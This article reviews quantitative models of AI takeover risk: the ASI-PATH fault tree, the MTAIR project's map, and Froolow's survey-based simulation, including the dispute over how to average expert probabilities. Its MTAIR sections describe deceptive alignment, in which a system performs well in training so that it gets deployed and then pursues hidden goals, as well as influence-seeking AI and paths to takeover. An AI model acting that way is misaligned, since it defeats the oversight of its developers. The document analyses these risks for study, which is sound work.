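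| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 51% |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90.5% |

They set the other three conditions to 100% because the disagreement was not about those conditions. Multiplying the weighted values gives a 25% probability of catastrophe. Using only Bostrom's positions gives 51%, using only Goertzel's gives 10%, and weighting the two equally gives 26%.

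The 25% and 26% figures are close mostly by coincidence. Baum and colleagues favour Goertzel's position on two conditions and Bostrom's on the third, and the effects nearly cancel. Most of the fivefold gap between Goertzel's and Bostrom's results comes from the conditions about goals. Moving from Goertzel's position to Bostrom's multiplies the result by 1.2 for containment, by 2.25 for human attempts and by 1.9 for the AI's own goals.

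The paper gives only the weighted average, but its inputs also imply a distribution. Either Goertzel or Bostrom could be right about each of the three conditions, which makes eight combinations. In the most likely combination, with a weight of 57%, Goertzel is right about the first two conditions in the table and Bostrom is right about the last. The risk in that case is 19%, which is also the median. Combinations with a risk above 40% have a total weight of 27%, and they raise the mean to 25%.

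This calculation treats the three disagreements as independent. With equal weights, independence gives a mean of 26%. If one of the two men were right about all three, with each equally likely to be the one, the mean would be about 31%.

Neither expert supplied the probabilities. Baum and colleagues say they chose the values with little effort, mainly as an illustration, so the result is not a forecast. They think 25% is probably too high, since it isn't certain that anyone will create a seed AI. If the probability of someone creating one were 30%, for example, the result would fall to 7.6%. Both experts could also be wrong, in which case the probability of takeover could be almost anything.

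The breakdown is more useful for comparing policies. Strong confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but an AI with little human contact may find it harder to learn human values. Suppose confinement cut the chance of containment failure from 51% to 40%. The total risk would still rise if confinement also raised the chance of failing to make the AI's goals safe from 55% to more than about 70%. Baum and colleagues describe this trade-off but do not estimate its size.

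### Self-improvement and alternative routes

ASI-PATH has separate events for creating a seed AI and for hard and soft takeoffs, so two forecasters can see whether they disagree about these events or about something else. The MTAIR project later included takeoff speed in its much larger map. Carlsmith's six premises do not mention self-improvement, so a forecaster who expects a fast takeoff can only raise the probabilities of the premises it would affect.

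But ASI-PATH requires self-improvement, so it leaves out takeovers that happen any other way. The simpler tree in Barrett and Baum's companion chapter has an OR gate at this point, because people might build an ASI directly. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) also describes a gradual takeover, in which people hand more and more of the economy to many connected AI systems until they can no longer take it back. Baum lists the ability of AI systems to increase their own intelligence as one of seven characteristics that may matter for takeover, but does not claim that any of them is strictly necessary. He judged that the language models of the time fell well short of what takeover might require, but wrote that he would be much more concerned if such models were doing most of the leading research on language models.

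The extra routes in a fault tree also make dependence between events harder to handle. A chain of six links has 15 pairs that might depend on each other, while the 30 goal-safety events in ASI-PATH have 435. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independent inputs, usually without good reason, since an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. They also found no consensus on which AI risks suit fault trees, Bayesian networks or other diagrams.

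## The MTAIR project's map of the AI risk debate

The MTAIR project tried to map the wider debate about AI risk, including whether AI could improve itself in the way Barrett and Baum's fault tree requires. It started from a diagram of disagreements among AI safety researchers.

The diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) has a box for each disputed question, with arrows joining the boxes. One box covers whether AI will jump suddenly to human-level ability. Someone who expects a jump should put less trust in plans to fix mistakes along the way, because there would be less time for trial and error. The arrows stand for loose evidence of this kind rather than strict logic, and they have no probabilities attached. Cottier and Shah left out premises that most safety researchers already shared. A commenter pointed out that the diagram also omits misuse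 of AI and the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default.

The MTAIR project added hypotheses and newer research to the diagram, and planned to turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. Its leaders were Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and David Manheim. Cottier also joined the project. The laboratory funded the first year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, later supported members from outside the laboratory.

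Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, presented the unfinished model as a sequence of eight posts and asked readers for criticism. Clarke, Cottier and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, then brought the work together in a report, which goes through the model in this order:

1. Analogies and general beliefs about intelligence
2. Paths to high-level machine intelligence
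3. How AI capabilities might advance, including self-improvement and sudden jumps
4. Learned optimisation, in which training produces a system with goals of its own
5. The effects of safety research
6. Failure modes, including takeover and a gradual loss of control

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that, individually or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do, or can quickly learn to do it. The project avoided the term AGI because many people think it assumes too much about what advanced AI will be like.

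On the map, an oval is usually a single hypothesis or quantity, and a box with a bold outline is a module, which opens into a smaller diagram. An arrow means that information about one node changes the estimate for another, whether or not one causes the other. For example, if HLMI is likely to arrive soon, few breakthroughs can be left. The map therefore has an arrow from the arrival date to the number of remaining breakthroughs, although the date doesn't cause the number.

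### Analogies and paths to HLMI

The analogies module draws on human evolution, human culture, the brain, machine learning and the history of AI. It uses them to estimate how hard it is to improve intelligence around the human level, and whether improvement gets rapidly harder beyond that. It also estimates whether intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, and whether progress depends mainly on intelligence or on things that nobody can speed up, such as slow physical experiments.

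For example, if human ancestors became intelligent quickly without much stronger selection for intelligence, then improvements probably did not get much harder near the human level. But evolution may be a weak analogy for AI, because humans evolved language late, whereas AI systems learned to handle it much earlier in their development.

The project therefore separated whether a claim is true from how much evidence it provides about AI. It used a naive Bayes classifier to combine the claims. This method multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the strength of each piece of evidence. Suppose the odds that improvements are easy start at 1 to 1, and a certain fact about the brain is 1.5 times as likely if they are easy as if they are not. Learning that fact raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Three such facts raise it to 77%, because the odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. "Naive" refers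 to the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is known. If all three facts were the same discovery in different words, the probability should stay at 60%.

The next part of the map covers when HLMI will arrive and what kind it will be. It includes seven routes:

- evolutionary algorithms
- current deep learning with ordinary improvements
- a mixture of statistical and symbolic methods
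- methods from cognitive science
- whole brain emulation
- systems that imitate the brain's low-level processes without copying a whole brain
- any other method

Each route needs enough hardware and the right software. The model estimates the hardware available in a given year by dividing the budget of a possible HLMI project by the price of computing. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021. A large government effort would raise it to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, in line with the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project.

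The project estimated the hardware required using five reference points called anchors, four of them from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's work on AI timelines. The human lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 86 billion neurons by the computation each performs in a year and by the 18 years it takes to grow up. It then adds an allowance for the head start that evolution gives a newborn. The evolutionary anchor is based on the computation performed by all nervous systems from the first neurons to humans, and on the computation needed to simulate their surroundings.

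The model takes the date of HLMI from whichever route succeeds first. This tends to make the forecast too early, because the earliest of several uncertain dates is often an underestimate. Each route succeeds only when its last requirement is met, which tends to make the forecast too late, because the latest date is often an overestimate. The project did not know which bias was larger and corrected neither.

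### Sudden jumps and takeoff speed

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) separates two ideas that people often treat as one. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability around the time of HLMI that doesn't depend on self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which HLMI speeds up the development of better HLMI, and it could begin years after HLMI arrives. The paper shows why the distinction matters by summarizing the well-known positions of AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano and economist Robin Hanson.

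| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Accelerates with no significant doublings on the way | Accelerates, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles every few years or more slowly |
| Many projects have comparable HLMI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

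Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about whether one project will be far ahead when it starts.

A sudden jump could happen if only a few breakthroughs remain, so that the last one covers much of the distance. It could also happen if the last step is a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. Whole brain emulation is a likely example, since an emulation that is 99% complete would probably have far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one. Finally, a jump could happen if hardware is the last obstacle and systems with slightly too little of it are much less capable than HLMI.

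Software improvements could cause an intelligence explosion only if they do not become steeply harder, intelligence has no low ceiling, and slow physical processes do not hold research back. Hardware could also cause one, if HLMI designs better chips that then run more HLMI. Martin and Eth concede that the map leaves out the possibility that software and hardware together could sustain an explosion that neither could alone.

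The MTAIR researchers also concede that their map treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as nearly the same thing. A model might improve steadily on a language test and then suddenly become useful enough to run a company. Whether that counts as a jump depends on which of the three the forecaster is measuring.

### Learned optimisation and safety research

Training can produce a mesa-optimiser, a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (Cottier, 2021) illustrates the danger with a program trained to find the shortest way out of a maze. If every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit, the program may learn to look for red doors. It would still be good at searching, but in a new maze it would search for the wrong thing.

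A more serious case is deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well during training so that its developers will deploy it and it can then pursue its real goal. The learned optimisation module passes an estimate of this danger to the part of the map that covers whether HLMI will seek influence over people.

Some safety research programmes aim to give HLMI the right goals on the first attempt, which would make the speed of later progress less important. Others aim to make it corrigible, meaning that it lets developers fix problems as they appear. This second approach depends heavily on having enough time, and it is more likely to fail if takeoff is fast or the system is deceptive. The team was still working out how many of the programmes were meant to reduce risk, so its arrows from safety research were only approximate.

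### From a sudden jump to catastrophe

Cottier, Eth and Martin (2021), in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, describe the final part of the map. One of its main outcomes is a catastrophe caused by a misaligned project with a decisive strategic advantage. A project here means an HLMI together with any people who can direct it. The path from a sudden jump to this outcome runs through these nodes:

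1. **Discontinuity around HLMI.** The first HLMI is far more capable than any earlier system. The path breaks here if progress is gradual, although high fixed costs could still leave only a few projects in the lead.
2. **HLMI is Distributed.** The answer has to be no, so that one project stays ahead. Rivals could break the path by copying the leader's methods, or projects could trade code and trained abilities.
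3. **Governing systems.** Governments, laws, institutions and other AI projects all fail to stop the leader from gathering power. Success by any of them could break the path.
4. **Chance of a single HLMI achieving a decisive advantage.** The leader's head start is large enough to overcome everyone else. The path breaks if competitors catch up first.
5. **Influence-seeking behaviour.** A project that could take over also has to try. It may do so because its HLMI seeks influence, or because the HLMI is obedient and its operators order it to take power. If neither is true, the path breaks.
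6. **Misaligned HLMI.** Developers neither align the system in advance nor manage to correct it later. Success at either would break the path, unless the people in charge would themselves use an obedient HLMI to cause a catastrophe.

The last node is an AND gate that requires the leading project to gain a decisive advantage and to be misaligned. If both conditions hold, an existential catastrophe follows by assumption.

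The size of the necessary head start is very uncertain. Cottier, Eth and Martin set an upper limit by imagining a project that takes over by outgrowing the rest of the world economy. If the project produces 1% of world output when it reaches HLMI, and the rest of the economy doesn't grow, its output must double about 6.6 times to match everyone else's. That requires a lead of almost seven months if its output doubles every month, or almost seven years if it doubles every year. A project that could manipulate people or seize resources might need a much shorter lead. They point out that Napoleon built his Grande Armée while he was taking over Europe, not beforehand.

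A sudden jump affects both sides of the final AND gate. It helps one project pull ahead, and it also leaves less time to correct a misaligned system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a jump is 20%. After a jump, the leading project has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and a 60% chance of being misaligned. Without a jump, the chances are 10% and 30%. If the two conditions are otherwise independent, the probability of catastrophe by this path is

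0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 8.4%

The overall probability is 18% for a decisive advantage and 36% for misalignment. Multiplying them gives only 6.5%, which is too low because it ignores their common cause. The example also shows why people argue so much about sudden jumps. The estimated risk is 30% for someone certain that a jump will happen, but only 3% for someone certain that it won't.

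### Catastrophe without a dominant project

If no project or coalition gains a decisive advantage, the map still has paths to three other failures, grouped under the heading "Loss of Control".

In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many HLMI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, and civilisation drifts irreversibly off course. In a correlated automation failure, misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from humans. Both scenarios require misaligned HLMI and are more likely if society depends on AI so heavily that people can't switch it off.

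The third failure, "Extreme Moloch", requires no misalignment. AI does what its users want, but competition between people or groups destroys most of what they value. This outcome and deliberate misuse both fall outside Carlsmith's definition of takeover, so a total probability for the whole map would not be comparable with his 5%.

Cottier, Eth and Martin acknowledge several simplifications in this part of the map. Its outcomes are more clear-cut than real events would be, and it cannot represent a world with both aligned and misaligned HLMI or a recovery after a temporary loss of control.

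### Putting numbers on the map

Analytica can do the calculation above for a whole network. Each node at the start of the map needs a probability or a distribution, and each later node needs a rule for combining its inputs. The rule can be an AND or OR gate, a table of conditional probabilities, or a formula. The project planned to run a Monte Carlo simulation over the network, using estimates from one group of experts, a weighted average across all of them, or a user's own numbers. A funder could then adjust one node, such as the success of a safety programme, and see how much the risk of each catastrophe changed.

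However, the network cannot contain loops. Early AI could make the economy grow, which would pay for more AI research and speed up growth further, but an arrow can represent only one direction of that influence.

The project planned to collect experts' probabilities later. Manheim's *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post in the sequence, says the first task is to find out whether experts mean the same things by the same words. If researchers define mesa-optimisers differently, they will be estimating the probability of different events when asked how likely one is to emerge. People who have never worried about the problem may be unable to give an estimate, which would bias the results towards the views of those who have.

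The project therefore began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. An interviewer gives an expert a set of cards with terms from AI safety and asks the expert to group them, explain the groups and add any missing terms. Comparing the results shows where experts think about the subject differently. The team had not found a good way to summarise these sessions other than describing them at length.

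The team would ask for probabilities only after this step, along with a measure of each expert's confidence. Some answers could also change the map. If an expert said that hardware progress depends on whether AI speeds up economic growth, the modeller could add an arrow between the two. Choosing the experts was another problem, because evolutionary biologists might be the best judges of one node and machine learning researchers of another, while general forecasters might give better-calibrated numbers than either.

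Manheim used "meta-uncertainty" more broadly than the project's later article did. In his post, the term covers anything that should lower confidence in the whole model, including the poor record of long-term forecasts, biased experts, mistakes in the map's structure and possibilities nobody has thought of. He planned to add these doubts to the model explicitly but had not decided how. For simplicity, he expected to represent experts' confidence as second-order distributions.

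### How far the project got

When the posts appeared, quantification was still mostly at the planning stage. The forecasts of computing power and of when HLMI would arrive were the most quantified, with formulas and some starting values. The team planned to use lognormal distributions, which can span several orders of magnitude, for the hardware anchors and the rate of economic growth after HLMI.

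Other parts had only rough categories. Martin and Eth suggested that "few" remaining breakthroughs might mean up to two new paradigms and nine smaller advances, while an "intermediate" number might mean three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 advances. But they had not settled what counted as a breakthrough. The team did not know how to model the chance that software combining statistical and symbolic methods would succeed, and asked readers for suggestions. The module on whether HLMI would act as an agent with a single overall goal was unfinished, although the estimate of influence-seeking depended on it.

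The posts gave no probability for any of the final catastrophes. The team had tested its elicitation methods only on its own members, so the map held no values from outside experts. The map is best read as a detailed account of which questions matter and how they connect. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that scenarios for AI catastrophe had become more sophisticated but methods for estimating their likelihood were still limited.

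After the 2022 report, work continued on a smaller scale. Englander then quantified parts of the analysis with Lonnie Chrisman and Max Henrion of Lumina, the company that makes Analytica, according to *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study on Analytica's website. In 2023 project members published a numerical model, but they based it on Carlsmith's six premises instead of the full map.

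The labour involved was one obstacle to going further. In the *Preface* to a 2025 thesis on automating this kind of work, Meyer credits the MTAIR team with showing that people could model arguments about AI risk formally, but calls its method "arduously manual".

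## Froolow's simulation of the six premises

The MTAIR map had a detailed structure but almost no numbers. In October 2022 Bates, writing on the forums as Froolow, instead kept a short chain of premises like Carlsmith's and collected numbers for it.

Froolow first searched the archives of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI risk, for models that set out the steps to a catastrophe and gave each step a probability. Well-known works by Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not qualify because they contain no such probabilities. In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (Froolow, 2022), he then asked other forum users what he had missed, and one sent him a spreadsheet of estimates by reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The eleven models he ended up with were all the same model with different probabilities, one set from Carlsmith and ten from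 reviewers.

These numbers answered Carlsmith's question rather than the Future Fund's, so Bates wrote a survey of his own.

### The survey

Froolow (2022) opened the ten-minute survey to forum readers on 9 October, in *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*. Forty-two people from LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten answered. Fourteen called themselves experts, either fully or marginally.

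Each question after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the first assumes that someone has invented AGI.

| Link | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
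| The AGI receives "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

Froolow's model also has six premises, but they differ from Carlsmith's. It drops his first premise, that building APS systems becomes possible and affordable, and adds a new third premise to separate loss of control from misuse. Its fourth premise requires only that an AGI gets the power to do serious damage, whereas Carlsmith's fourth requires the damage to happen and to exceed a trillion dollars.

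The new third link greatly reduces the total. Without it, the product for all respondents would be about 30%. The link excludes cases that people would have caused on purpose, though these may also be catastrophes.

The survey also asked directly for the probability of the whole event, and the answers averaged 23.2% for all respondents and 39.1% for the experts. Bates took the rough agreement between these averages and the products as a sign that people had answered consistently.

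Experts and other respondents differed most on the fifth link, containment. Bates thinks this disagreement explains almost all of the gap between the two groups' totals. Based on the averages, it seems to explain only a little over half, since raising the containment link alone to the experts' 75.9% would lift the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with the experts' 29.6%. He also warns that the experts may be a biased group, since people who already find AI alarming are the most likely to become experts on it.

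### Flaws in the questions and the data

Bates had no training in survey design and lists several mistakes in the survey. He did not tell people whether to assume that no other catastrophe would come first. Some assumed this and others did not, so he expects the answers to be slightly too high. Respondents also understood "alignment" in different ways. The form accepted only single numbers, although some people held views that a single number can't express, such as a belief that a step is either very likely or very unlikely. Seven respondents expected AGI after 2070 and three more in 2070 itself, although the fund's question assumed that it would arrive by then. Their answers did not differ significantly from the rest, so he kept them.

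The wording of the containment link was also ambiguous. In a comment on *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, the respondent Thomas Kwa explained why he had answered 70%. He put the chance that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI would disempower humanity above 80%, but he thought the first AGI deployed would probably be less capable than that. It might fail to take over, and other systems might become powerful enough days or years later. Someone thinking only of the first system would give a lower answer than someone thinking of all the systems that follow. Bates acknowledges a related problem in the model, which assumes that people only ever invent one AGI and so misdescribes the risk if containing one system doesn't contain the next.

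About a third of the respondents typed "50%" where the form asked for "50", and a checking question at the end caught these errors. The only opinions Bates changed were answers of 0%, which he replaced with 1%, and answers of 100%, which he replaced with 99%. He did this because he averaged odds, and a probability of 100% has infinite odds. He also assumed that people who wrote 0% or 100% meant "almost certain". As a result, an answer of 99.9%, which he left alone, counts as more confident than an answer of 100%.

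Replacing answers of 0% with 1% also affects the simulation. If one of 42 people had answered 0% on some link, about one run in 42 would have drawn that answer and produced a risk of exactly zero. With 1% instead, those runs produce a very low but nonzero risk.

### How a synthetic estimate works

Bates borrowed his method from the work of Sandberg and colleagues on alien civilisations. He thinks it suits problems where the answer is a product of conditional probabilities, those probabilities are very uncertain, and one outcome is enormously different from all the others. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI probably covers fewer orders of magnitude than the uncertainty about alien life.

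The method builds each estimate from several people's answers:

1. For the first link, pick one respondent at random and copy that person's answer.
2. For the second link, pick again at random from all the respondents, and do the same for the other four.
3. Multiply the six answers to get one synthetic estimate.
4. Repeat the whole procedure thousands of times.

The table below shows three invented respondents and two of the synthetic estimates their answers could produce. The letters in the last two rows show whose answer the draw selected.

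| | Incentives | Alignment harder | No misuse | High-impact inputs | Containment fails | Catastrophe | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 95% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 60% | 90% | 25.9% |
| Respondent B | 99% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Respondent C | 90% | 10% | 80% | 95% | 90% | 95% | 5.8% |
| Synthetic 1 | 99% (B) | 10% (C) | 70% (A) | 90% (A) | 5% (B) | 95% (C) | 0.3% |
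| Synthetic 2 | 99% (B) | 80% (A) | 80% (C) | 95% (C) | 90% (C) | 95% (C) | 51.5% |

The first synthetic estimate is lower than any of the three respondents' own estimates because it combines C's optimism about alignment with B's optimism about containment. The second uses neither of those answers and is about twice A's estimate. Combining the three respondents' answers in all 3⁶ = 729 possible ways gives estimates with a mean of 12.7% and a median of 4.5%.

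With 42 respondents who each answer all six questions, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations of answers. The chance that a run takes all six answers from the same person is about one in 131 million, so almost none of the simulated estimates represent an actual respondent's view.

Bates attributes the surplus of low results to the same asymmetry as in the six-link example. One very low draw makes the whole estimate low, while the estimate is high only if all six draws are fairly high.

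### The results of 5,000 runs

Bates ran the simulation 5,000 times on the full set of answers. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds over all the runs. The arithmetic mean is about 9.65%. The choice of mean mattered for the prize, because 1.6% is below the fund's 3% threshold for the full award, while 9.65% is above even the 7% threshold for the smaller one.

The 1.6% is an approximation because Froolow's computer could not calculate the 5,000th root in the formula. He says the approximation is close.

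The fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Bates describes as the effect of adding uncertainty, also reflects how he averaged the survey answers and summarised the simulation runs. The averages in the survey table are geometric means of odds, which give great weight to answers near 100%. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, for instance, the ordinary mean is 83% and the geometric mean of odds is 99%. When Bates multiplied the ordinary means of the survey answers, he got 9.74% without a simulation. Independent draws have to reproduce that product on average, apart from chance and small differences due to unanswered questions. The fall from 18.7% to the simulation's average of 9.65% therefore comes from how he averaged the answers to each link. The rest of the fall, to 1.6%, comes from how he summarised the runs, which drew most of the objections.

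The spread of the runs is roughly as follows.

| Simulated risk | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | 51% |
| 3% to 7% | 13% |
| 7% to 35% | 28% |
| Above 35% | 8% |

The 28% is what remains after subtracting the other three bands. Accounts differ on the share of runs with the lowest risks. Bates writes that about 38% of the runs fall in the "very low" category and about 13% fall between that category and 3%, while a reader of the essay quoted 33% for risks below 1%. Either way, about half of the runs are below 3%.

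The half of the runs with a risk below 3% can contribute at most 1.5 percentage points to the mean of 9.65%. About 5% of the runs have a risk of 50% or more, and these contribute at least 2.5 points, which is more than the safer half contributes.

### What Bates concludes from the distribution

Bates says that he does not want to over-emphasise the 1.6%. He mainly argues that the distribution is at least as important as any central estimate. He treats each run as a possible world, and concludes that the risk in the actual world is more likely than not below 3%. He compares planning for the average risk with selling trousers that have 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person.

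Froolow adds that a pessimist could use the same results, because anyone who learned that the risk was not below 3% would have to raise their estimate sharply. The bands above imply that the average risk in the runs at or above 3% is about 17% to 20%, roughly twice the overall mean.

For this reason he recommends that funders prepare separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which one they are in. In a high-risk world, it might be worth giving up many of the economic benefits of AGI to prevent a takeover. In a low-risk world, governments could treat AGI somewhat as they treat natural pandemics, with light precautions at first and a huge effort if something goes wrong. He thinks knowing which world they are in could save trillions of dollars that would otherwise be spent on unnecessary protection.

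He does not conclude that AI risk is negligible. He writes that he would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to a stranger if a doctor told him it carried a 1.6% chance of death. He also expects that most safety work that was cost-effective at the fund's estimate would still be cost-effective at his.

### Five checks on the result

Bates chose two alternative sets of inputs in advance, to show that he had not picked the data to suit his conclusion. The first was the answers of the 14 experts, which produced the flattest distribution and the highest geometric mean of odds. The results were still skewed towards low values, so the skew doesn't depend on uninformed respondents. But only 35% to 40% of the runs were below 3%, so the claim that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% fails for this group.

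The second set used the estimates of Carlsmith and his ten reviewers, adjusted to fit the fund's question. Bates set the probability that someone builds the systems to 100% and multiplied the odds of every other estimate by 1.5, so that a probability of 40% (odds of 2 to 3) becomes 50% (odds of 1 to 1). With these adjustments, Carlsmith's own figures give a product of 15.2%. This is not independent evidence for the fund's estimate of 15%, because Bates chose the factor of 1.5 to reproduce that estimate and admits that the factor has no theoretical basis. Again, 35% to 40% of the runs were below 3%, so a chain with a central estimate near 15% can still produce many low results.

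He then ran the simulation on the same eleven sets of estimates without adjusting them, to rule out the survey as the source of the skew. The results largely rule it out, because low-risk runs were again much more common than high-risk ones. However, Carlsmith's figures multiply to only about 5%, so a large share of runs below 3% is less surprising here than in the main simulation.

The fourth check was for errors in the spreadsheet. If the method itself produced low results, it would do so even when the inputs were nearly certain. Bates made 20 copies of each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, each differing from the original by at most 1%, and drew from those. The results stayed close to Carlsmith's 5%, as they should, because the product would reach only 5.7% even if all six probabilities rose by a percentage point. The spreadsheet evidently multiplies correctly and adds no skew. This check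 does not test whether the wide spread of the survey answers is the right input.

In his last check, Bates shortened the chain to four links to address a possible objection that a modeller can make any risk look tiny by adding uncertain steps. He merged permanent disempowerment with existential catastrophe, because the two may be inseparable, and treated any real-world deployment as enough to give an AGI access to high-impact inputs. The share of very low-risk runs fell somewhat, and results as low as one in a million disappeared, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed.

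This is a weaker test than it looks, because a merged link keeps the product of the two original answers. If disempowerment were the same thing as catastrophe, the last link would have a probability of 100%, and the product of the survey averages would rise from 18.7% to 21.5%. Treating access to high-impact inputs as certain too would raise it to 25.2%. Merging the links only stops the simulation from drawing the paired answers from different people. The simulation still treats the other links as independent, although Bates himself calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

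## What Froolow's simulation does and does not show

Most of the objections to the essay concern its headline figure of 1.6%. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the average used to produce it, the comparison with alien civilisations, the mixing of different people's answers, and the influence of a few very low ones. Some also thought that a chain of steps was the wrong way to model the risk. Bates answered most of these objections in the thread under his forum name, and he conceded more there than in the essay.

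### The average behind the 1.6%

The random draws barely lower the survey estimate. Using the ordinary mean for each link instead of the geometric mean of odds roughly halves it, from 18.7% to 9.74%. Summarising the runs by the geometric mean of odds then divides that result by six.

The essay's own distribution is inconsistent with a 1.6% probability of catastrophe. In 7.6% of the runs, the risk is above 35%. A commenter pointed out that if each run is a possible world, these runs alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.66%, to the overall probability. Another 13% or so of the runs have a risk between 3% and 7%, and about 28% have a risk between 7% and 35%. Including them raises the minimum to 5.0%.

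A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in the prizes, objected that bets should use the ordinary mean of the probabilities. In their example, the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The mean chance of winning is 25%, so the bet earns $5 on average, but a player who used the geometric mean of odds would estimate a 9% chance and turn it down.

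Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. The contest rules let entrants interpret probability differently from the fund. He thought his deeper disagreement with the fund was about relying on single numbers. He tried to defend his choice in a footnote about rules for scoring forecasts, but later told readers to ignore it because he no longer knew what he had meant. None of this supports 1.6% as an answer to the prize question, because the fund had described its probabilities as betting odds.

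### When the geometric mean of odds is a good average

The case for the geometric mean of odds is much stronger when the task is to merge forecasts. Jaime Sevilla, whose advice Bates followed, relies on two comparisons with real outcomes that favoured the geometric mean. One covered 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters, and the other about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions, its Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the ordinary mean.

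Sevilla also argues that the ordinary mean wastes information from confident experts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it one chance in 1,000. The mean is about 5%. If the insider says one in 10,000 instead, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that forecasters get the same result whether they merge their forecasts before or after updating on new evidence, so the group updates as a single consistent forecaster would. Suppose two forecasters start at 10% and 1%, and both then learn something that multiplies their odds by five. Their merged forecast is 14.3% in either order. With the ordinary mean, it is 22.5% if they merge first and 20.3% if they update first.

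*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) compares these averages with a fully Bayesian approach, in which a person treats other people's opinions as evidence. If everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, a weighted arithmetic mean can match the Bayesian result only in trivial cases. A geometric mean can also match it in nontrivial cases, and under certain assumptions geometric averaging is equivalent to the Bayesian approach.

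Toby Ord, who worked on the Fermi paradox with Sandberg and colleagues, objected to using the geometric mean of odds as a general rule. His example is a choice between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble on a prize worth 500, where one expert puts the probability of winning at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the ordinary mean of the two probabilities, but only about 5 using the geometric mean of odds. If the second expert said one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds would rank the certain 10 above even a gamble for 500,000. Ord thinks this is clearly wrong, since the first expert may well be right.

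In another of Ord's examples, two experts put the annual chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%. The ordinary mean of the two probabilities implies an expected lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 100. But if either expert could be right, the expected lifespan is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, which is 505. Ord recommends working out the result under each estimate, then averaging the results. When the result is the probability of one event, his method gives the ordinary mean.

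The right way to combine opinions depends on what each person knows that the others don't, and in some cases no average gives the right answer. For example, A, B and C are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. A and B each look only at their own card, and both say that C has a 50% chance of winning. This means that neither of them has the king, so C must have it, but any average of 50% and 50% is 50%.

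Sevilla accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that the ordinary mean is correct when experts reason from incompatible assumptions. He still preferred the geometric mean of odds for experts who had each considered all the arguments, but less confidently than before. The ordinary mean also has a weakness that mirrors Ord's first example. If one expert in ten says 90%, the mean cannot fall below 9%, however sure the other nine are that the event won't happen.

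Bates treats his runs as alternative worlds, only one of which is real, so Sevilla and Ord would both take the ordinary mean of the runs.

### Counting civilisations and betting on one event

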